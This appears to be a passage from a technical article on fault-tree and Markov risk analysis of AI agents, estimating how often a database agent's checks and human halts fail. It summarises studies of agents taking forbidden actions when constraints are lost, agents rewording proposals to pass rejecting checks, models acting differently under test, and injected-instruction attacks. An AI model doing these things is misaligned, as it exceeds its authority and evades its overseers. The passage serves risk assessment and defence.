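                    − P(S1 and S2) − P(S1 and S3) − P(S2 and S3)
                    + P(S1 and S2 and S3)
```

In the inclusion-exclusion formula, the probability that several cut sets occur together counts each basic event only once, even if more than one of the sets contains it. The formula is exact, but each additional cut set roughly doubles the number of terms, and 20 sets produce more than a million.

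Analysts therefore often use the rare-event sum, which adds the cut sets' probabilities and ignores their overlaps. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the sum is accurate to within 10% if the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and usually still accurate if a few are higher. They advise a better method when the sum exceeds 0.1.

Another common approximation is the minimal-cut upper bound, 1 − (1 − P(S1)) × (1 − P(S2)) × …, with one factor for each cut set. It would be exact if the cut sets were independent. Collet (1996), in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, found that it is only negligibly more accurate than the simple sum when all the basic events are improbable.

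Neither approximation is accurate when failures are likely. Suppose a botched release makes the agent issue destructive commands in a database language that the checks barely cover. For illustration, let A be 0.8, B 0.9, C 0.5, and each check's miss rate 0.8.

| Method | Ordinary values | Botched release |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event sum | 1.6500 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.729 |
| Minimal-cut upper bound | 1.6500 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.596 |
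| Exact | 1.6487 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.544 |

In ordinary conditions, the methods differ by less than 0.1%. After the botched release, the sum gives an impossibly high probability for the top event. The top event requires both A and B, so its probability cannot exceed 0.72, the probability that they occur together.

The upper bound is too high because the two cut sets share A and B. If one set has occurred, A and B have too, which makes the other set more likely. *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) proves this for cut sets with events in common. The paper deals with nuclear plants after strong earthquakes, when so many components are likely to fail that the probability of core damage may be 0.8 or higher.

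The "upper bound" can be too low when events are mutually exclusive. Suppose a company sends half of its actions to an old version of a judge and half to a new one. If use of the old version is one cut set and use of the new version is another, one of them always occurs. The true probability is 1, but the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The analyst should add the probabilities of mutually exclusive cut sets and delete any cut set that requires both versions at once.

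Large trees introduce another error because the software leaves out some cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues report trees with more than a million cut sets, for which programs discard any set whose probability is below a cutoff such as 10⁻¹². Discarding sets lowers the result while ignoring overlaps raises it, and Weglian notes that there is no way to tell at what point the overestimate outweighs the underestimate. The cutoff must also suit the unit of exposure. Applied per action, a cutoff of 10⁻⁷ would remove {A, B, R, J1, J2}, which accounts for two fifths of the database agent's risk.

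### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram gives the exact probability without listing the overlaps. The analyst, or more often a program, picks one basic event and splits the problem into the case where it occurs and the case where it doesn't. For an event X with probability p:

P(Top) = p × P(Top if X occurs) + (1 − p) × P(Top if X does not occur)

The program repeats the split with the next event until every branch ends in 1 (the top event occurs) or 0 (it doesn't). Taking the database agent's events in the order A, B, C, R, J1, J2, only two routes end in 1:

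- A, B and C occur: 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁷.
- A and B occur, C does not, and R, J1 and J2 occur: 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.998 × 0.0013 = 0.6487 × 10⁻⁷.

No action can follow both routes, so the probability that an action follows either one is exactly the sum of their probabilities, 1.6487 × 10⁻⁷. The factor of 0.998 replaces the subtraction at the OR gate.

For six events, this is no easier than the earlier arithmetic. It saves work in large trees, where many branches lead to identical remaining problems, because the program stores each distinct problem and computes its probability only once. The work therefore depends on the number of nodes in the diagram rather than the number of overlaps between cut sets.

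The diagram can still become unmanageably large if the events are in a bad order. For example, a system might have ten pairs of backups and fail if both members of any pair fail. If the members of each pair are next to each other in the order, the diagram needs 20 nodes. If the first members of all ten pairs come before the second members, it needs 2,046, because it needs separate branches for every combination of failures among the first members. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every tree, so programs rely on rules of thumb.

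Some programs combine the methods. RiskSpectrum, the nuclear risk software that Bäckström and colleagues develop, builds a diagram from the cut sets that contribute most and applies the cruder upper bound to the rest. If the diagram exceeds its memory limit, the program moves more sets to the upper bound. The upper bound's inaccuracy matters little when the sets it covers are improbable, but they are not improbable after a strong earthquake, so the 2026 version groups many of them into blocks and includes the blocks in the diagram.

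An exact probability doesn't replace the cut sets, which show an engineer which combinations to break. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

### When order and time matter

The calculations so far treat the tree as static, ignoring the order and duration of events. The resulting probability can be badly wrong when people are trying to stop damage in progress.

Suppose the agent has begun overwriting customer records. The damage becomes irreversible after 10 minutes on average, and the engineers halt the agent after 2 minutes on average. Suppose also that both times are exponential, meaning that the chance of the event in the next second is always the same, however long everyone has already waited. Harm then arrives at a rate of 1/10 per minute and the halt at a rate of 1/2. Harm wins the race if it arrives at some time t while the halt has not yet happened:

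```
P(harm first) = ∫ (1/10) · e^(−t/10) · e^(−t/2) dt,  from t = 0 to infinity
              = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/2)
              = 1/6
```

Comparing the averages would suggest that the engineers always halt the agent before the damage becomes irreversible. A static tree could be just as misleading. It might use an AND gate to join "the damage becomes irreversible within an hour", which has a probability of 0.998, and "nobody halts the agent within an hour", which has a probability of about 10⁻¹³. The resulting risk would be practically zero. Both probabilities are correct, but the engineers can halt the agent within an hour and still be too late if the damage became irreversible in the third minute.

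The probability that damage becomes irreversible before the system is halted depends on the spread of the two times as well as their means. If halting always took exactly 2 minutes and only the time to irreversible damage varied, the probability would be 0.18. If the damage always took exactly 10 minutes to become irreversible and only the halting time varied, it would be 0.007. Real halting times are unlikely to be exponentially distributed, since nobody can read an alert and act on it in the first second, so an analyst should look at both the mean and the spread of times in drills.

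Human intervention can be almost useless when harm happens quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. If harm took nine seconds on average and halting still took two minutes, the harm would occur before the halt 93% of the time. In such a case, protection has to come from a check before execution or a way to undo the change afterwards.

### Dynamic fault trees and Markov models

A dynamic fault tree adds gates for order and dependence, including the PRIORITY AND gate. A functional dependency gate makes several components fail when a trigger event occurs, as when a network failure cuts off every computer on it. A SPARE gate represents backups that start in sequence. Each spare has a dormancy factor, which multiplies its failure rate while it waits. The factor is 0 for a spare that can't fail before use and 1 for one that fails at the same rate as the working part.

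Software usually solves these gates by converting them into a Markov model. The model consists of the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them, and the next move depends only on the current state. The model for the race between harm and halt has three states: damage in progress, halted, and irreversible harm. The last two are absorbing, meaning the system never leaves them.

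Adding states makes the model more realistic. Suppose the engineers take 1 minute on average to notice the damage and another minute to halt the agent. In each stage, the probability that they finish before harm occurs is 1/(1 + 1/10) = 0.909. The probability that they succeed in both is 0.826, so harm occurs first 17% of the time, about the same as before. If noticing takes 30 minutes on average and halting still takes 1, harm occurs first 77% of the time, so the team needs a better alarm more than a faster way to halt the agent.

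The disadvantage of Markov models is their size. A system of 20 components that each either work or don't has more than a million states. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore divide the tree into independent modules and use a Markov model only where order matters. Three modules with 1,000 states each are easy to solve separately, but a single model of all three would need a billion states.

They demonstrate this on a hypothetical computer system during a 100-hour mission. Markov models give failure probabilities of 0.0140 for its processors and 0.0186 for its memory. Binary decision diagrams give 0.0358 for the software, screen and operator, and a negligible 10⁻⁸ for the communication lines. Any of the four can bring down the system, so an OR gate combines them into a system failure probability of 1 − (0.9860 × 0.9814 × 0.9642) = 0.067. The database agent would need even less Markov modeling,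 because only B, the failure to halt and restore, involves a race. The analyst could calculate B with a small Markov model and put the result into the static tree.

### A comparison of four highway pilots

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the length of operation can affect a comparison between designs. It models a Level 4 highway pilot, which drives a car on highways without human supervision, and compares four ways of protecting it against failures.

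| Design | Arrangement | Response to failures |
|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three channels each perform the whole driving task, and two voters pass on the majority's commands | Continues with the remaining channels |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | One system drives, one monitors, and one can bring the car to a stop | Starts an emergency response after any single failure |
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | A primary and a backup layer each have a controller and a monitor | Continues while the primary layer works |
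| AD-EYE | One channel drives within limits set by a monitor, with a separate fallback | Tends to stop early, but less readily than the channel-wise design |

The models are stochastic activity networks, diagrams in which tokens stand for working components and randomly timed events move the tokens. The car is always working, safely stopped, or unsafe. Complex components, such as a driving channel, fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and simple ones, such as a voter, at 10⁻⁶. In the baseline, 87.5% of complex failures are independent and the rest have a common cause. A failed complex component produces wrong output 30% of the time and no output the rest of the time. If no part of the system can decide what to do, the car attempts a pre-programmed emergency stop, which succeeds 85% of the time.

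Over periods of up to 35,000 operating hours, the layer-wise design was the safest, followed by the channel-wise one. Triple redundancy kept the car running longest if its channels rarely disagreed. The channels run different software, so they can disagree even when they all work. At one disagreement per 10,000 hours, triple redundancy became the worst design on safety, reliability and mean time to failure.

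The safety ranking changed when Drago and colleagues ran the models until every car had stopped or become unsafe. AD-EYE was then the most likely to end safely, followed by the channel-wise design. The layer-wise design did about as well as triple redundancy with rare disagreements. Designs that continue after a failure are more useful in the meantime, but they accumulate further failures. Because the models include no repairs, the ranking over the service interval is more relevant than the long-run ranking for a car with regular maintenance.

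Varying the success rate of the emergency stop between 75% and 95% did not affect how long the car ran, but it changed the share of safe endings, especially for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which depend on that manoeuvre most. More frequent wrong output led to more unsafe endings in the designs that continue after failures. A larger share of independent failures shortened the mean time to failure of every design. This does not mean that common-cause failures are beneficial, because the model divides a fixed failure rate between independent and common-cause failures, so one shared failure replaces several separate ones that would have begun earlier.

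Drago and colleagues gave all four designs the same component failure rates because they lacked the data to distinguish them. They did not validate the results against real vehicles, and they present them as comparisons, not as predictions of how often a car would crash. The company running the database agent faces the same underlying choice if one judge goes offline. It can stop the agent or continue with the remaining checks. A static tree with fixed miss rates represents only one of these policies at a time, but a Markov model can include the failure, the period of weaker checking and the repair.

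### A Markov model of agent failure paths

In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) apply an absorbing Markov model directly to agents. They first describe a failure as a path through layers of the system. In their warehouse robot, corrupted sensor readings contaminate the data, the computation runs late, and the robot misses its deadline for stopping and moves unsafely. In their banking agent, a corrupted record affects the agent's decisions, a delayed review fails to catch the problem, and the error spreads into loan handling.

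The model then follows the system through states such as compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. The catastrophic state is absorbing, meaning the system cannot leave it. K measures the value of the controls by dividing the probability of catastrophe under a baseline policy by the probability with the controls in place, both over the same fixed period. If K is 1, the controls do not reduce the probability of catastrophe relative to the baseline.

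| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds, with controls | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Implied probability under the baseline policy | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Residual risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| Mean score in 5,000 simulated runs | 2,553,038 | 954,231 |
| 95th percentile of those runs | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

Each calculation starts with a fault already in the system, so the 0.506 is closer to the probability of the second half of a cut set than to a top-event probability. It doesn't mean that a robot has an even chance of disaster every 0.75 seconds. An analyst would still need to multiply it by the frequency of such faults.

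The residual risk score multiplies ratings for frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and amplification, then divides the product by K. The scores are uncalibrated and suitable only for comparison, according to Karim and colleagues, and the comparison depends heavily on the ratings. The robot's score is 2.7 times the banking agent's, and its assigned severity and amplification together account for a factor of 2.6. The simulated runs use the same assumed parameters, so they don't test those ratings.

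K is more useful for a fault tree because it compares two probabilities from the same model and doesn't involve the severity ratings. However, it depends on the period chosen. So does the penalty that Karim and colleagues add to the score for time spent in an unobservable degraded state. This penalty is negligible over a period of 0.75 seconds, but it becomes the largest part of the score in a hospital example that covers a 12-hour shift.

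## Estimating the probability of each basic event

The database agent's top-event probability of 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ depends on six illustrative inputs. A company would have to replace these with its own estimates before relying on the result, and it would have much better evidence for some than for others.

### Three kinds of number

A pump in a nuclear power plant can fail to start when operators need it, stop while it is running, or be out of service for maintenance. A report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives industry averages for these events, and each event requires a different kind of number.

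| Kind of number | Meaning | Example in the database system |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per demand | Share of the occasions when a component has to act on which it fails | A judge misses 1 harmful change in 10 |
| Failure rate | Failures per hour of operation | An alarm process stops working 0.0001 times per hour |
| Unavailability | Share of the time a component is out of service | A debugging setting bypasses the checks 0.2% of the time |

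Converting a failure rate into a probability requires a time period. At λ failures per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), so the alarm process has a 0.24% chance of stopping within a day and a 7% chance within 30 days. An hourly rate makes no sense for a judge's wrong verdicts, because they depend on the actions it reads, not on how long it has been running.

Each basic event's probability must also be conditional on the events before it. For example, J1 is the miss rate for unauthorised destructive changes that reach the first judge. If only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, but its J1 is 1.

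Success probabilities also need to account for whether earlier layers succeeded. In the caregiving robot example of *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, the second layer succeeds 90% of the time overall, but 94% when the first has succeeded. The third succeeds 92% of the time overall, but 96% when the first two have succeeded. Multiplying the overall figures gives a 21% chance that at least one layer fails, while the conditional figures give 14%. For a series of checks, multiplying the overall miss rates may instead underestimate the chance that a faulty change passes them all, since a change that one check missed may be unusually hard for the next to catch.

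Retries also raise the probability that a harmful change gets through. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A judge that misses 10% of harmful changes would let at least one through 41% of the time in five attempts and 65% of the time in ten. Ten attempts at passing all three checks raise the illustrative probability from 0.0013 to 0.013. Each revised proposal is a new action in the database tree, so the per-attempt probability applies there, but a tree built per task would need the probability across all attempts.

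The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a fixed rule returns the same result every time the agent submits the same text. An agent that rewrites its proposal after reading why a check rejected it may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

### Failures that nobody notices

Engineers soon notice a crashed judge if the system then blocks every action. They may not notice an alarm that has stopped working, because they also see no alerts when nothing is wrong. Suppose the alarm fails silently at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test it every T hours. A failure occurs in about λT of the intervals between tests. It is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so the alarm is down for T/2 hours on average before the next test reveals it:

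```
Unavailability ≈ λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

Tested every 720 hours:  0.0001 × 720 / 2 = 0.036   (3.6%)
Tested every 24 hours:   0.0001 × 24 / 2  = 0.0012  (0.12%)
```

The approximation works when λT is small. For the 720-hour interval, the exact figure is 3.5%. If the same alarm failed visibly and engineers repaired it in two hours, it would be down only 0.02% of the time.

The test has to exercise the function that might fail. One way to test a database alarm is to make a destructive change to a dummy table and wait for the alert. Checking only that the alarm process is running won't reveal that it has lost permission to read the database's log.

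The formula also applies to C if the bypass is a debugging setting that someone forgets to switch off. If that happens once every 5,000 hours, or about every seven months, auditing the configuration weekly gives C a probability of 0.017. The top event is then about 5.5 times as probable as in the baseline. Keeping C at 0.002 would require an audit every 20 hours.

### Operating records

Records of the system's own operation are the strongest evidence, because they come from the tasks and people that the tree describes. To get a rate from these records, an analyst must divide the number of failures by exposure, such as miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, demonstrate this with California's records of disengagements, in which a self-driving car under test leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements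 and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per mile (0.593 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.083 for Waymo).

Waymo's monthly counts in the same records show clustering, with a variance about twice what independent random events would produce. An analysis that ignored this suggested a slight downward trend, but when Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to account for it, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. An agent's failures probably cluster in the same way.

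Which events get recorded matters just as much. Disengagement records omit hazards in which nobody took over from the car. Similarly, a log of blocked proposals omits the harmful changes that every check missed, so an estimate of A based on it would be too low. The company could correct for this by having engineers review a random sample of the changes that ran.

Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) proposes continuously supplying a vehicle's fault tree with data from such records. Engineers would turn fleet and simulator data into histograms of the time between violations of each safety metric. Software would then draw values from the histograms and propagate them up the tree to produce a distribution for the top event. The paper's reason for using histograms is that a single failure probability is adequate for hardware but not for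 software or machine learning.

The proposal compares simulated with real data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all categories, where P and Q are a category's shares in the two distributions. If live traffic (P) is 80% reads, 15% updates and 5% deletions, but a test set (Q) is 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is 0.20. Engineers would investigate the largest divergences first and repeat the comparison after deployment.

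Edge Case Research acknowledges that nobody has established how much divergence is safe, and that the tree may omit conditions nobody foresaw. The divergence is also not weighted by danger, so a shift among harmless reads can raise it more than a shift among deletions. It does become infinite, which is an unmistakable warning, when live traffic includes a category that the test set lacks, because Q is zero for that category.

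### Labelled test sets and small samples

When failures are too rare or too damaging to wait for, the analyst can assemble a test set of actions whose correct verdicts are known and count the check's mistakes on it. The analyst can use this test set to estimate R, J1 and J2, but not A, because the analyst chose how many harmful actions to include.

Suppose a judge misses 20 of 200 harmful changes. The estimated miss rate is 10%, and the 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval runs from 6.2% to 15.0%. The chance of 20 or fewer misses would be 2.5% if the true miss rate were 15.0%, and the chance of 20 or more would also be 2.5% if it were 6.2%. For rare harms, the lower bound gives little information. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is often zero unless the number of samples is extremely large.

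The usual textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus a margin, breaks down when there are no failures at all, because the margin is zero too. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that exact bounds are still easy to compute. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had never had a particular complication, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients. (It is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n.)

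| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| J1 is at most 0.10 | 30 |
| B is at most 0.05 | 60 |
| C is at most 0.002 | 1,500 |
| A is at most 0.001 | 3,000 |
| A probability is at most 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| The top event is at most 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ | 18 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 100,000 from 300,000 to about 474,000. The component also has to be considerably more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is exactly 1 in 100,000, it will get through 300,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 74% if the true probability is 1 in a million.

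Testing basic events separately takes thousands of trials, while testing the whole system would take millions, but the analyst then has to trust the tree's structure and its assumptions about independence.

The trials must be independent, and a hundred rewordings of one command are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The trials must also resemble live actions, which is harder to ensure because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

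### Creating the conditions for failure

An average from a test set doesn't show which conditions produced the failures. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied the conditions for an event much like A, in which an agent on a legitimate task exceeds its authority. They ran agents in a simulated environment and switched three factors on or off:

- Pressure, such as an imminent release deadline.
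- Lost constraints. A summary replaced the agent's full history and left out what it was not allowed to do.
- Unsafe opportunity. A tool for a forbidden action became available partway through the task, although a permitted route remained open.

Each of five models ran six kinds of task under eight combinations of factors, with five repetitions, for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action had an observable effect, so blocked attempts did not count.

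| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints intact | 0 of 300 | 28 of 300 (9.3%) |
| Constraints lost | 0 of 300 | 165 of 300 (55%) |

Pressure mattered much less. Overall it raised the rate from 14.5% to 17.7%, and in the worst cell from 49% to 61%.

Ying and colleagues then applied all three factors to ten new kinds of task and found loss of control in 62% of 250 runs. When they repeated those runs with the constraints restored, they found none. Shortening the history did not by itself cause failures. In four of the ten kinds of task, there were no failures in 100 runs when the summaries kept the constraints, compared with failures in 87% of runs when the summaries omitted them.

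These percentages can't go straight into a fault tree, because the experimenters arranged for the dangerous conditions to occur. The analyst has to supply their frequency. Suppose 1 task in 100 offers the agent an unsafe action, and the summary has lost the relevant constraint in 5% of those cases:

```
P(loss of control per task) = 0.01 × (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.093)
                            ≈ 0.0012
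```

About three quarters of this estimate comes from tasks with the constraints intact, where 9.3% of runs failed. The published totals imply that all of those failures came from one kind of task, recovering missing research files, in which the forbidden action was contacting an outside service. With the constraints intact, 28 of 50 runs of that task failed, compared with none of the 250 runs of the other five kinds. For an agent whose work resembles those five, the estimate falls to about 0.0003.

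The zeros need caution too. For the 250 runs with restored constraints, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2%. But those runs covered 50 combinations of model and task, each run five times. If runs of the same combination nearly always end the same way, there are effectively 50 trials, and the limit is closer to 6%.

### Injecting hardware faults

In fault injection, experimenters damage a component and observe what the rest of the system does. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, 2026) flipped two bits in a randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of stored numbers that determine a model's output. They chose two bits because the error correction in modern graphics processors can repair a single flipped bit. The damage lasted for the whole run, while the agent's software and tools stayed intact. The study covered 218 tasks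 and 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault.

Some faults made the model repeat one token until it reached its output limit. Others led to malformed tool calls. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, the rates under fault varied widely between models:

| Model | Endless repetition | Malformed tool calls | Recovery after malformed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
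| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

No agent recovered from endless repetition, because the test ended any run that produced no valid action. After a malformed call, agents sometimes noticed that nothing had changed or checked the call against the tool's specification, then tried again. On a set of smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its output grew by 51%.

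The most troublesome cases for a fault tree were well-formed actions with wrong content, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a transaction. A check for malformed commands would pass them. Averages also hid damaging individual faults. The success rate of attacks through text planted in the agent's inputs barely changed across all faults, but it rose from 31% to 43% when Rubey and colleagues replayed one fault across every AgentDojo task. The agent still did its ordinary work as well as before.

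As with the experiment on lost constraints, every rate assumes that the fault has already occurred. If the fault affected one run in a million, a 4.2-point loss of accuracy would add about four wrong results per 100 million runs. The frequency of memory errors has to come from data-centre records. In a live service, a damaged weight could persist across many tasks until someone reloads the model, so the failures would cluster. Fault injection therefore gives good evidence of how a failure spreads and whether the system recovers, but weak evidence of how often failures start. Pan and colleagues want field observations to confirm mechanisms found with constructed faults before anyone uses those mechanisms to estimate failure rates.

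### Tables of human error

Nuclear engineers lacked failure data for people, so they compiled tables of human error probabilities. The best known are in the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann developed at Sandia Laboratories. The analyst splits a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for the working conditions, and allows for the chance that someone catches the mistake.

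One THERP analysis covers workers connecting emergency ventilation to processing tanks after an earthquake. The first maintainer connects it wrongly with probability 0.003. A second maintainer and the operator who verifies the work each fail to correct the mistake with probability 0.5. The flow indicator fails to reveal it with probability 0.15. The probability that the ventilation stays wrongly connected is therefore 0.003 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.0001.

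The values of 0.5 are useful for anyone modelling human approval of an agent's work. If the analyst had also given the second maintainer an error probability of 0.003 instead of 0.5, the result would have been more than 150 times lower. A person checking a colleague's work does not judge it independently of the colleague, and an engineer approving a change that three automated checks have already passed probably does not judge it independently of those checks.

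For the database agent, the tables could give a rough value for the chance that an engineer skips the step that turns the checks back on. They are less suitable for B because the numbers describe plant staff following written procedures, not an on-call engineer trying to understand what a software agent has done. Different analysts have also reached very different figures for the same task. Timed drills with the company's own staff would be better evidence.

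### Structured expert judgement

When there are no records, tests or tables from which to estimate a probability, experts can estimate it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI use this approach for cyberattacks that use AI. They divide an attack into steps, much as a fault tree would, and ask experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

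The experts first estimate alone, then discuss their reasoning and revise their estimates. The organisers combine the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes is meant to curb overconfidence. The experts also do calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning.

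To connect the estimates to AI capabilities, Murray and colleagues ask experts what the probability would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest a model could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A complete risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve estimates they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and measured the ability to spot bad estimates, not to produce good ones. The researchers also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, and its estimates of how much AI would help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of similar skills.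 This consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since a biased estimator can be consistent too.

Dividing a step into narrower questions makes each one easier to answer, but experts may imagine different mechanisms, and their combined answers may not describe a coherent scenario. Broad questions also let experts consider possibilities that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when dividing it further would introduce more error than it removes. They also warn that their ranges express uncertainty about average values and probably understate extreme losses.

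For the database agent, expert judgement is best suited to events that are new or that the company can't safely stage. It can supply a starting value and a plausible range, but it isn't precise enough to justify reporting probabilities to three decimal places.

### Updating an estimate with new data

Bayesian updating combines a starting estimate, the prior, with new observations. For a probability, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, which behaves like a record of imaginary trials. Suppose the company's engineers judge that B is about 0.05, and the analyst gives their opinion the weight of 20 drills with one failure. The engineers then run 30 real drills and fail to restore the data in time in four of them:

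```
Updated B = (1 + 4) / (20 + 30) = 5/50 = 0.10
```

The estimate and the top-event probability both double. The drills alone would have given an estimate of 13%. If all 30 drills had succeeded, the updated estimate would have been 1/50, or 2%, while the drills alone would have given an implausible estimate of zero.

The weight given to the prior is a judgement. If the analyst had treated the engineers' opinion as worth 2,000 drills, four failures in 30 would have raised the estimate for B only from 0.050 to 0.051. Reporting the result under both a weak and a strong prior shows how much of it comes from the data.

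*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism compounds when an analyst combines probabilities from the rule of three. Bayesian methods also avoid this problem, because the analyst can combine full distributions instead of their upper limits. Suppose two independent components each pass 300 trials without a failure. The rule limits each failure probability to 0.01, and multiplying the limits gives 0.0001. If every failure probability was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true product exceeds 0.0001 is about 0.8%, compared with about 5% for each separate limit.

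*Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) converts fault trees for self-driving cars into Bayesian networks, in which evidence about one event changes the probabilities of connected events throughout the network. In a case study of failures to detect objects, the largest contributors were occlusion (posterior probability 59%) and adverse weather (46%).

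### When an estimate expires

Failure estimates for pumps go out of date slowly, but an estimate for an agent can become invalid in one release. The report for the NRC updated its averages because plant performance had improved since the 1980s and early 1990s. Between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, malformed calls under fault became more than five times as common, while endless repetition became much rarer. A team that reused its Qwen3.6 estimates would have underestimated malformed calls and overestimated repetition.

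The value of A can change even if the model doesn't. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, failures depended largely on whether a summary kept the constraints, so an update to the software that shortens an agent's history could suddenly change A. A new kind of task could too, because with all three factors present, the failure rate ranged from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for rolling back a production system. The rate also ranged from 30% to 92% across models, so little of the old estimate would still apply after replacing the model and adding a new task at the same time.

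Pan and colleagues call for the same retesting after a change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow as after a change of model. For a fault tree, this means storing each probability with the number of trials and failures behind it, the date, and the versions and kinds of task it covers. After a change, the old results can still serve as a weak prior. For example, an analyst might count 200 trials of the previous judge as 20 and then run a fresh test set on the new one. The figure of 20 is a guess about how similar the two judges are, and the fresh results should soon outweigh the prior.

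## Accounting for checks that fail together

Separate tests of three checks show how often each one misses a harmful change, but not how often all three miss the same one. For the database agent, the baseline calculation multiplied the miss rates: 0.13 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0013. Multiplying them is the riskiest step in the analysis. If the estimate of one miss rate is half the true value, the product is also half what it should be. But if the checks tend to miss the same changes, the true rate of all three missing the same change could be as high as 0.10, the smallest of the three miss rates and 77 times the product.

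Multiplying the checks' miss rates can produce a larger error when the checks are better. Two checks that each miss 1 change in 10 could both miss up to 10 times as many changes as the product implies. If each misses 1 in 1,000, both could miss up to 1,000 times as many. Testing the checks separately cannot reveal this error, because each miss rate can be accurate while the product is badly wrong.

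### Sources of dependence

Stamatelatos and colleagues define a common-cause failure as two or more components failing at or near the same time from a shared cause. Their examples include valves that workers installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. They reserve the term for failures whose cause the tree does not already show as an event, so that the analyst doesn't count the same cause twice.

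Checks on an agent can fail together when they share a service, as the two judges did in the earlier example of a provider outage. These failures appear in uptime records, and adding a second provider prevents most of them.

Judges can also share a model or training data. Two judges that run on the same model share many weaknesses even if their prompts differ. Using two different models may help less than expected. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, the source of the caregiving robot example, notes that leading language models share much of their training data.

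Checks share a blind spot when they make the same mistaken assumption or lack the same information. Suppose all three database checks read only the text of a statement. A command to delete every order is harmless on a test copy but destructive on the live database, and the text may not show which one the agent is using. Giving one of the checks the connection details would help, but adding a fourth check that reads the same text would not.

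Finally, some cases are hard for every check, even when the checks have complete information and work in different ways. One example might be a long migration script in which two harmless-looking statements destroy data when they run in sequence. Replacing a model or provider does little to help with such cases.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers faced the problem of hard cases long before language models. In N-version programming, several people independently write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

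Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time.

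At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 126 such cases would be expected. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

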